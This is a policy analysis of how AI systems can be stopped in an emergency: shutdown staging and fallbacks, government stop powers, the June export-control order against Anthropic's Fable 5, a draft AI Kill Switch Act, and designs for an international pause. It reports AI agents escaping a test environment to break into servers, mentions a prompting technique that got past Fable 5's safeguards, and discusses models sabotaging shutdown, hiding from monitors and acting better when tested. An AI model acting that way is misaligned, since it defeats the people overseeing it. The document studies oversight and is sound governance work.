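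OpenAI offered evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company rebuilt the hardest tasks from the July test and added tempting security systems for a model to attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack these systems in 56% of the tests that instructed it to develop attacks, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model may behave better in a test that resembles a famous incident.

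The summer also produced one encouraging result for a linked system. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. By 30 July Anthropic had found and reported three similar break-ins, and it then paused the tests involved, all within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. No rule required either company to act. A direct alert could have started Anthropic's search earlier.

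### What a stop breaks

The summer pauses mostly affected research, so they are little guide to what happens when a model that other organisations rely on is withdrawn. The effects depend on what the model does. A hospital that uses one to draft letters would lose some time, but if it uses one to decide which scans a doctor should see first, a sudden stop could delay urgent treatment. A bank's agent might stop halfway through a batch of payments, with no clear record of which ones had gone out.

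Organisations can limit this harm in advance by depending less on any one model. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its foreign counterparts recommends never giving agents unrestricted access, especially to critical systems or sensitive data. Stopping an agent that prepares payments for a person to approve does less damage than stopping one that sends them itself, and the first agent is less dangerous while it runs.

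A fallback model could keep essential services going during a pause. It would usually be an older or simpler model that the organisation has already tested on the same work. It should not share the fault that caused the pause, so a model from another developer may be better than another version from the same family. But that model could also be unavailable in a linked pause, when several developers stop at once. For the most critical tasks, the fallback should probably be a procedure that trained staff can carry out without AI.

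Developers can also shut down a service in stages. They might first disable a model's software tools while it continues to answer questions, then refuse new tasks, let safe ones already running finish, and finally close the service. Hospitals and payment companies could keep limited access the longest. Because staging gives a dangerous system more time to act, it suits a fault that causes harm slowly, such as bad medical advice, but is a poor response to an agent that is breaking into servers. A regulator could reduce the conflict between stopping quickly and keeping essential services running by approving a short list of essential uses in advance, with tools disabled, so that nobody has to argue about exceptions during an emergency.

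Rehearsals would show whether these plans work. The article in Gulf News recommends independent tests of whether staff can find a problem, contain it and restore service safely, and says that organisations should agree beforehand on who can stop a system and who can approve its restart. A useful exercise would switch a model off for an hour, at a quiet time and with warning, and record which services failed. Staff would then practise restarting in the right order, checking unfinished payments and changed records before they reconnect the agent. The exercise should include the cloud company and at least one major customer, because a plan that works inside the developer's offices can still fail if the developer can't reach a customer such as a hospital.

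## Which governments can order a stop today?

When a developer cannot or will not use its own off switch, a government needs legal authority to force a stop. Few governments have that authority over frontier AI. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop provisions in only seven. Most of the seven apply to a service or its use, and none is aimed at a training run.

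| Power | Who can give the order | What it can stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The sale or supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| China's rules on generative and human-like AI services | Cyberspace regulators and other departments | A service | In force since August 2023 and July 2026 |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | A running system | In force |
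| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | State authorities | A system involved in a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to a model, on the department's reading | In force; that reading is disputed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A running model | Bill introduced on 23 July 2026; not law as of early October |

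### Powers in force

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision that applies to the general-purpose model itself, as opposed to the systems and services built on it. Because the power concerns the European market, it would probably not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research prototype in July. The Act's rules for high-risk systems also call for a "stop" button, which the people using the system may press but public authorities may not.

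Under China's written rules, a provider usually gets a chance to fix a problem before regulators can stop its service. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious, usually after warnings and a correction order. The rules on human-like services, in force since 15 July 2026, require the provider to limit or stop its own service if it discovers a major security threat. Regulators can order the service to stop if the provider refuses to fix the problem. Perez observes that China built these rules to control information. The government may well have informal ways to stop a Chinese company faster, but another country could not rely on them in its plans.

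South Korea has the power that looks most like an emergency stop. The head of any central agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because so many officials can use it and no office is set up to do so. Vietnam's authorities can require a temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident. Neither country is home to a leading frontier developer, so their orders would mostly affect local use of foreign models.

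The United States, where most frontier developers are, has no law designed for stopping an AI system. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews before release and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The reporting laws in California and New York give officials no power to halt a model. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the resulting model and every derivative they controlled, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. When the federal government wanted to stop a model in June 2026, it used export controls.

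### The June 2026 order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

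Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said that until further notice Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

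The restrictions lasted 18 days and ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a letter dated 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

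By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt notice of serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick's first letter had set no conditions for lifting the order, so the two sides apparently worked them out while the models were off.

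It is hard to judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the Commerce Department published no findings of its own.

#### Was it a lawful use of export controls?

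Lutnick cited two authorities. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it when exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The second authority fits the order poorly because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner. It is also unclear whether a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer has imported anything. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the owner releases the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture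 or source code, so calling each exchange a release is "a considerable stretch". Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. The essay counters that the rules already exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented on these grounds. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is more favourable, finding the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the Commerce Department withdrew it a week later.

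#### What the order could and could not reach

A national government can quickly stop a closed model worldwide. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down under the June order. No foreign government had to agree, because one American company controlled the service. The order is evidence against the strongest version of the evasion argument, at least for products.

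The order did much less to limit the ability that had worried officials. It did not cover other models that could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also did not require Anthropic to stop training, and it did not stop the company's American staff from using the models.

The order came quickly partly because it skipped steps. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Foreign users got no warning. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), losing the models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. A linked system would need these allies' cooperation, and they learned in June that Washington could cut off their defenders'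 access to the models without consulting them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. Anadolu Agency described OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face attack as the immediate catalyst. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the incident explains the timing of the bill's introduction better than its wording.

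The provisions below come from that draft, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

To be covered, a company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. It must also offer the system to outsiders and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions every year.

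Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as graduated measures such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

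**What triggers an order.** The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
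- loss of control, which means pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary decides whether to issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance through audits, inspections or data from the system. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline for doing so.

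**Review.** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order.

Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from the system. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system takes in more than the maximum fine every day, so a very large developer could choose to pay and carry on. The Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene.

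The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the draft bill is narrower. Evidence of a credible risk matters when the Secretary writes the rules on what companies must be able to do. An emergency order requires an incident that has already happened, so a dangerous test result would not be enough.

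A related US House bill, Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, a developer might have to report the same incident to two departments, only one of which could order a stop.

#### Would it have covered the July attack?

The draft probably would not cover this incident, because it excludes incidents that happen during structured tests and the agents were taking one. One could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, since the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that everything the agents did was part of the test.

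The other reason is that OpenAI had never offered its research prototype to customers or earned anything from it. On a strict reading, the company would be covered for its commercial models but not for the prototype, which did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, so this objection would not apply to it.

CISA could extend the draft bill to internal models through its annual update of who and what is covered. Only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing, because the bill does not let CISA change the definition of a covered incident. Removing the exclusion entirely would be a mistake, since testers need to provoke bad behaviour safely, but the bill could end the exclusion as soon as a system gets out of the test environment.

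Even with both gaps closed, the order would have come late. The bill sets the same 15-day reporting deadline as California, so OpenAI's report would again have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version of the prototype. To order a stop sooner, CISA would have had to learn of the attack some other way. The bill also contains no explicit power to stop a training run, although some of the early escapes happened during training.

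The June dispute would not have qualified either, because users bypassing a safeguard does not show that the model pursued a goal of its own, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. The bill is about losing control of a system, and covers misuse only indirectly, if the damage is great enough. It would also leave the Commerce Department's claimed powers unchanged, so a government that could not meet the bill's conditions might use export controls again.

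### Three objections to an emergency power

#### A false sense of safety

A law called the AI Kill Switch Act could make people think the government can switch off dangerous AI. The law would not help with published or stolen weights, and it might not reach an agent's program on another company's server. Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping AI sound like an engineering problem, when the harder questions are about authority, evidence and coordination.

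His study of 1,213 recorded AI incidents partly supports creating a new legal power. He found no stop in about 80% of them. Of the 241 stops, 76 were company decisions, 58 were orders from government agencies and 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system. In 632 of the unstopped incidents, he judged that a stop had been possible but something it required was missing. In 506 of these, that was legal authority. For autonomous systems, which worry people most, what was missing was technical in 30 of 35 cases, so new legal powers might help least there.

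These numbers are uncertain, partly because two language models did the first round of coding and agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases. Perez also classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises that total. Of the 30 autonomous systems with a technical gap, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. The study is good evidence that stops usually come from agencies and companies rather than built-in switches, but it provides little evidence about frontier agents.

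#### Misuse against disfavoured companies

Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration before June. Bove reports that the Defense Department had designated it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This does not prove that the order was retaliation. OpenAI also delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But because the finding was unpublished and the letter was addressed to a single firm, nobody outside the government could rule out retaliation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available.

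Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants it to do so through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Kill Switch Act would come closer to that standard than what happened in June, because it names the triggers, requires consultation and a report to Congress, and provides for an appeal.

Court review offers limited protection because a pause of a few days would normally be over before any judge ruled on it. Reconsideration goes back to the official who gave the order and can take a week. The draft sets no deadline for the court and does not specify whether the court can suspend an order while it considers the case. Review would therefore mainly serve to discourage future bad orders.

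A time limit would do more, and it would also make an emergency pause more credible. The draft has none, so an order could in principle last as long as the one in June, or much longer. Congress could make each order lapse after, say, seven days unless the Secretary presented new evidence to a court.

#### Vague triggers

Three of the four triggers have no minimum level of harm. An agent that deletes the wrong files while trying to finish a task might count as pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, and a model that leaves something out of its written reasoning might count as concealing an intention. A literal reading of the bill could cover events that large developers see every week.

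The sponsors' safeguard is that orders must be proportionate, so a trivial incident would justify only a trivial order. This is reasonable but limited, because the same official decides whether an incident has occurred and what response is proportionate. A fixed threshold of harm would again mean waiting until people are hurt. Published examples, tested in exercises before an emergency, would give companies and judges a clearer basis for assessing an order.

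### What an emergency order should contain

Perez found that no law in force sets out how to coordinate a stop across the companies involved, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. His proposal has three main parts: a duty to keep a working stop at every place where someone could halt an agent, emergency power over both the developer and infrastructure such as servers and chips, and a right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence. He would also add safeguards for when the stop fails.

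Together with the lessons of June, this suggests that an order should specify:

- the system, and each company that has to act on it
- the sequence in which they act, and which essential services continue
- the evidence for the order, with secret details available at least to a court
- the weights, logs and other records that must survive the stop
- who confirms that every copy has stopped
- when the order expires, and what the developer must show to restart sooner

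The Kill Switch Act covers preservation and confirmation well. It applies to cloud companies and data-centre operators only if they meet its definition of a covered entity. It has no rules on sequence, expiry or resumption. Lutnick's first letter identified the models and the company but specified little else.

### Acting on a foreign regulator's alert

None of these powers expressly provides for a stop in response to an alert from a foreign regulator. In some cases an authority could treat the alert as evidence. South Korea's power, for example, depends on imminent harm, and its wording does not require the warning to come from a Korean source. But no authority has to consider such an alert or answer it by a deadline, and none has a rule about how much it must verify for itself.

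The EU has the closest existing model for extending one country's AI restriction to others. If the Commission finds that a member state was justified in restricting an AI system that breaks the AI Act's rules, every other member state must restrict it too. But this applies only among countries that share a legal system and a supervisor, and the Commission already has direct power over general-purpose models under Article 93.

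The Kill Switch Act would limit how the Secretary could respond to foreign alerts, because the Secretary could give orders only to "the covered entity at issue", meaning the company whose system was involved in the incident. Suppose European regulators warned that a French developer's agents had escaped through a flaw that American developers shared. The Secretary could investigate abroad, but could not order an American developer to pause until one of that developer's own systems had an incident.

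The Commerce Department could respond faster, if its reading of export law is correct. It can write to companies individually without waiting for an incident, so it could act on a foreign warning the same evening. This is currently the American power best suited to responding to such a warning, but it has the least settled legal basis and the fewest safeguards, and its main effect is to cut off foreigners' access.

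## How would an alert in one country stop work in the others?

No regulator today has to act on a foreign alert, so a linked system would need rules on who can declare a pause, who must obey it and what work it stops. Researchers have drafted several sets of such rules since 2023. Most of these researchers wanted to hold back dangerous training for years, and only parts of their designs suit a pause that must begin within a day or two.

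### The proposed designs

Some designs link companies by contract. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They describe four versions of this scheme, ranging from voluntary pausing to a legal duty.

Treaties would link governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one that relies on national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The fullest legal text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

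A pause could also work through AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their buyers, and legal controls on production and export. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions other researchers' idea of having countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure.

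| Design | Who decides on a pause | Who must comply | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure | Nobody | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, under a contract that makes a failed test the trigger | Developers that sign | Training and deployment of the failed model and similar ones, and publication of related research |
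| Mutual auditor | The auditor | Developers that hire it | The same |
| Required pausing | A national regulator, after a failed test | Developers under that country's law | The same |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | National AI safety institutes | Member states, which must stop their developers | Development of a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Compute Pause Button | A national regulator or treaty body | Operators of licensed chips | Large-scale computing on those chips |
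| MIRI's draft agreement | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Member states, which must stop anyone in their territory | A training run or a class of training runs |
| Shared keys | Any country that holds a key | Countries whose infrastructure needs that key | AI development on that infrastructure |

A contract can bind companies in different countries as soon as they sign it, so an American developer and a French one could hire the same auditor without waiting for either government. But a contract is weaker than a law, because a developer can usually pay the agreed penalty and carry on. Competitors that agree to stop work at the same time may also break competition law. Alaga and Schuett think that separate agreements with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, might avoid this problem, though they leave the legal analysis to others.

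They consider the mutual auditor close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. The auditor would test every participant's models, notify the others after a failure and decide when work could resume. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do this, ARC Evals (now METR). They expect developers to hesitate to give one auditor a power that could cost them billions of dollars.

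A legal duty to pause would be easier to enforce, but only within one country. When the regulator alerted other developers and asked them to suspend similar work, a foreign developer could ignore the request.

Under the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, AI safety institutes would evaluate models above a set amount of training compute during development. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so other institutes would often have to accept its results without repeating the tests. The proposed provisions do not specify how many institutes must agree or how soon a state must act.

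MIRI's draft is much more specific. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require approval for runs above 10²². American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve such a run in writing before it started. If monitoring then showed worrying behaviour, a Coalition Technical Body could order a pause to that run "or class of training runs" until it considered them safe. A linked system needs a power like this to pause a whole class of runs, so that one finding can stop similar work in every member country.

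In the draft, however, the power to pause is part of a much broader halt, so a government that rejected the halt would have to negotiate the pause separately. The draft also concentrates on training, so it would mostly not cover an agent that had already escaped onto other people's servers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on running finished models would be more invasive.

Treaties can also be slow to adjust. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a global moratorium whose members would meet at least once a year to review the limit on training compute. Under MIRI's proposal, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

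Controls on chips would reduce the need for other countries' cooperation. The Compute Pause Button would use expiring chip licences, which could run out after a set time or a set number of operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that developers could deliver a basic version within a year by updating the firmware of existing chips, but a well-resourced operator might tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years of research.

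Shared keys would be the strongest link and probably the easiest to abuse, because one country could stop another's AI development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that signatories won't have this ability and will comply mainly to protect their reputations.

MIRI's "off switch" would provide the means for a halt but would not settle who decides to use it. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the ability to stop should be uncontroversial even among people who disagree about whether to stop. That seems too hopeful, because an off switch makes a halt easier to impose. People who fear a halt therefore have a reason to oppose the switch, and everyone has a reason to care who controls it.

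#### Plans that companies keep to themselves

Even with a treaty, companies and regulators would need to know roughly what the others would do after an alarm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain clear triggers for a company's own safeguards but little about a joint response. They do not specify, for example, who should act if a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Anthropic has proposed one rule that depends on what other companies do, but it would allow a developer to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without those safeguards.

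Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file their threshold for acting, their planned response and the resources they had set aside. The authority could then find gaps, such as two companies that each plan to wait for the other. Good plans might earn a company access to public computing or government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own threshold was met could forfeit a bond.

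Mengesha supports this with experiments based on climate cooperation. When players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows the equivalent thresholds for AI. A registry would not find them, but it could reduce uncertainty about how others would respond. A country could start a registry without a treaty, and it would not oblige anyone to join a common pause.

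### One alert, hour by hour

Suppose five countries, A to E, have joined a linked system and agreed that all five must order a pause once two national authorities confirm an alert. A developer in country A is training a model with reinforcement learning when its monitors show that agents have used a flaw in widely used training software to copy some of the model's weights to a rented server. Developers in the other four countries use the same software. The case and its deadlines are invented.

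| Time since the alarm | What happens | Who does this today? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The developer stops the training run, and the cloud company isolates the rented server | Companies, under their own procedures |
| 4 hours | The developer reports to country A's regulator | Developers in the EU and California must report some incidents, mostly within days |
| 12 hours | Country A's regulator checks the developer's logs against the cloud company's records | No regulator has to do this by a deadline |
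| 13 hours | The regulator notifies the international body, which alerts all members | Nobody |
| 24 hours | Country B's regulator finds signs of the same flaw at one of its own developers and confirms the alert | Nobody |
| 30 hours | All five regulators order developers to stop reinforcement learning runs that use the software | Nobody |
| 48 hours | Developers and cloud companies confirm the stop, and the regulators inform the international body | Nobody |
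| Day 5 | Members review the evidence, and the pause lapses unless three of the five vote to extend it by a week | Nobody |
| Days 5 to 12 | If members extend the pause, each developer restarts after showing that it has fixed the flaw | Developers decide for themselves |

The developer stops its own run without waiting for anyone. Country A's regulator can also stop other developers in Country A at the 12-hour mark, because the two-country rule applies only to a joint pause.

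The eight-hour deadline for the regulator's check is probably the hardest to meet, because the regulator needs technical staff on call at night and a legal right to see the cloud company's records. If it can't finish in time, it should send the alert anyway and mark it as unconfirmed, so that country B can start its own search. The alert needs to name the software, describe the agents' behaviour and propose what to stop, but it can leave out nearly everything about the model.

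If country B and the other members find nothing, they still have the warning and can keep looking, but no joint pause begins.

In this example, the international body only passes on alerts, counts votes and records who has confirmed the stop. Each national regulator gives orders under its own law. This would be easier to set up than a world regulator, but each member would first need a law allowing it to stop a training run based on evidence from another country. As the previous section showed, the United States has no such law, and the EU's power covers models on its market.

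The order is also narrow. Finished models stay online, and training that does not use the faulty software continues. If investigators later find that the agents have an unusual ability to break out of any software, members would need to widen the order, which should require another vote.

The British and American institutes could do some of this work. Scholefield and colleagues note that the two have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the institutes have no power to order a joint pause. Mehta's early-warning proposal would have national coordinators pass on alerts, but these coordinators do not exist.

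The chain from the alarm to confirmation of the stop has seven steps and can fail at any of them. If each step has a 90% chance of happening on time, independently of the others, the whole chain has about a 48% chance of finishing on time (0.9⁷). At 98% per step, that rises to 87%. Regular drills would show which steps were slowest. In July OpenAI took ten days to stop every version of one model on its own systems, so 48 hours for five countries is an ambitious target, even though the work to be stopped is easier to identify here.

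### How many authorities should have to agree?

The rule could require more or fewer than two authorities to confirm the alert, and the best number depends on how often they make mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five authorities has a 2% chance per year of raising a false trigger and an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency in time.

If any one of the five authorities can trigger a pause, a year passes without a false pause only if none of them raises a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the yearly risk of a false pause is 9.6%. The system misses a real emergency only if all five authorities miss it, which has a 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, chance of happening. The table shows how these risks change when more authorities have to agree.

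| Authorities that must agree | Yearly risk of a false pause | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 5.8% |
| 4 | Near zero | 26% |
| 5 | Near zero | 67% |

If any one authority could trigger a pause, there would be a false pause about every ten years. Requiring two authorities to agree would reduce that to roughly one every 260 years, and the system would miss about one emergency in 150. False pauses would be even rarer than this estimate, because it counts any two mistakes in the same year, and mistakes made months apart would not confirm each other. Requiring all the authorities to agree would cause the system to miss two emergencies in three, even though each authority is fairly reliable.

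The choice also depends on what each kind of error costs. Let C be the cost of a false pause, L the loss from missing an emergency, and e the yearly chance that an emergency occurs. If F is the yearly risk of a false pause and M the chance of missing an emergency, the average yearly cost of a rule is:

F × C + e × M × L

If e is 5%, requiring two authorities leads to the least expected harm when a missed emergency is between about 1.5 and 290 times as harmful as a false pause. Above that range, one authority should be enough. A stolen copy of a very dangerous model might well do thousands of times as much harm as a few lost days of training, so members might want different rules for different alerts.

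Members could also require more authorities to agree to longer pauses. Any one authority could stop the specified work everywhere for 24 hours, two could extend the stop to four days, and three could extend it further. On the numbers above, members would face a 9.6% yearly risk of losing a day unnecessarily, but only a 0.4% risk of losing four. This seems better than requiring the same number of authorities in every situation.

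#### When the authorities share information

The calculation assumes that the five authorities make mistakes independently. As with the paired checks discussed earlier, this assumption fails if they all rely on the same report.

Suppose half of each authority's 2% risk comes from a misleading report that fools all five at once. The yearly risk of a false pause is then 1.1% if two must agree and about 1% if all five must, which is the lowest possible under any voting rule.

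The same problem affects missed emergencies. If a developer's report leaves out the crucial fact in one emergency out of ten, and no authority has another source, the system will miss at least 10% of emergencies, however many authorities the rule requires. A rule requiring two authorities would miss 10.1%, compared with 0.7% if the authorities' errors were independent, even though each authority recognises 80% of emergencies in both cases.

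This is a strong reason to define agreement by evidence as well as votes. If a regulator has only read country A's report, its agreement should not count as a second confirmation. To count, the regulator should have to examine a different company's machines, or at least records that the first developer did not supply.

### Could a country misuse the pause?

#### Holding back a rival

Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a government could have the same motive. The pause would help either of them catch up only if it affected the leader more, because stopping everyone equally would leave the gap unchanged.

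Suppose country B is four months behind country A and persuades one other member to support a 30-day pause on training runs above a certain size. Only developers in country A can afford runs that large. B continues with smaller runs and is three months behind when the pause ends. Four such pauses would let B catch up without breaking the rules.

A country might also start a pause by deliberately causing AI incidents, a tactic Finke warns someone could use to keep a long-term limit in place. The leading country is tempted to do the opposite and call an alarm about a rival's real fault unproven.

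Requiring two confirmations protects against one dishonest government but not against two dishonest allies. Members could require at least one confirmation from each rival bloc. If two of the five authorities belong to one bloc and three to the other, this rule raises the chance of missing a real emergency from 0.7% to 4.8%. That increase matters, but it may be worth accepting if neither bloc would trust the system otherwise.

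The scope of an order matters at least as much as the vote. An order that stops runs with a particular fault is harder to use against one country than an order that stops runs above a particular size. Members could also bar the country that raised the alarm from voting on an extension, and refuse a second pause on the same evidence. If these safeguards fail, an automatic end date limits the damage. A four-day pause based on a false alarm would delay the leader by four days at most, and the country that raised the alarm would lose much of its credibility.

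#### A veto for the major powers

MIRI's draft gives each member of the Executive Council a veto over the technical body's decisions. The American and Chinese governments could therefore each block a pause of one of their own country's training runs. Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects the two countries' power over AI, and that the agreement can respond faster if fewer countries have to approve changes.

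Both countries may insist on a veto before joining, but a veto is most useful to a government whose own developer caused the alarm. If both countries had to approve each pause, and each independently recognised 80% of emergencies, they would fail to approve a pause in 36% of real emergencies (1 − 0.8²). This excludes cases in which a government recognised the danger and refused anyway.

A veto does less damage if a pause begins automatically and continues until someone objects. A slow or unsure government then doesn't block the pause, and one that objects has to do so openly. Members could also bar vetoes during the first 72 hours. In MIRI's draft, urgent changes to its limits similarly take effect before the council approves them, but the draft sets no deadline or waiting period for a veto.

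Removing the veto altogether might achieve less than it seems to, because an international body cannot force a major power to switch off its own data centres. A government that lost a vote could still refuse. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs. A delayed veto is probably the best compromise, since most governments would more readily accept a three-day stop than give up the right to refuse a longer one.

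#### Power at the centre

An organisation that could stop AI work anywhere would be dangerous if a few governments or officials controlled it. They might use it to protect favoured companies, collect commercial secrets or keep other countries permanently behind. Barnett and Scher, researchers at MIRI, compare four possible futures and prefer an off switch followed by a halt. They rate its risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low, but its risk of bad "lock-in", which includes a stable global dictatorship, as medium.

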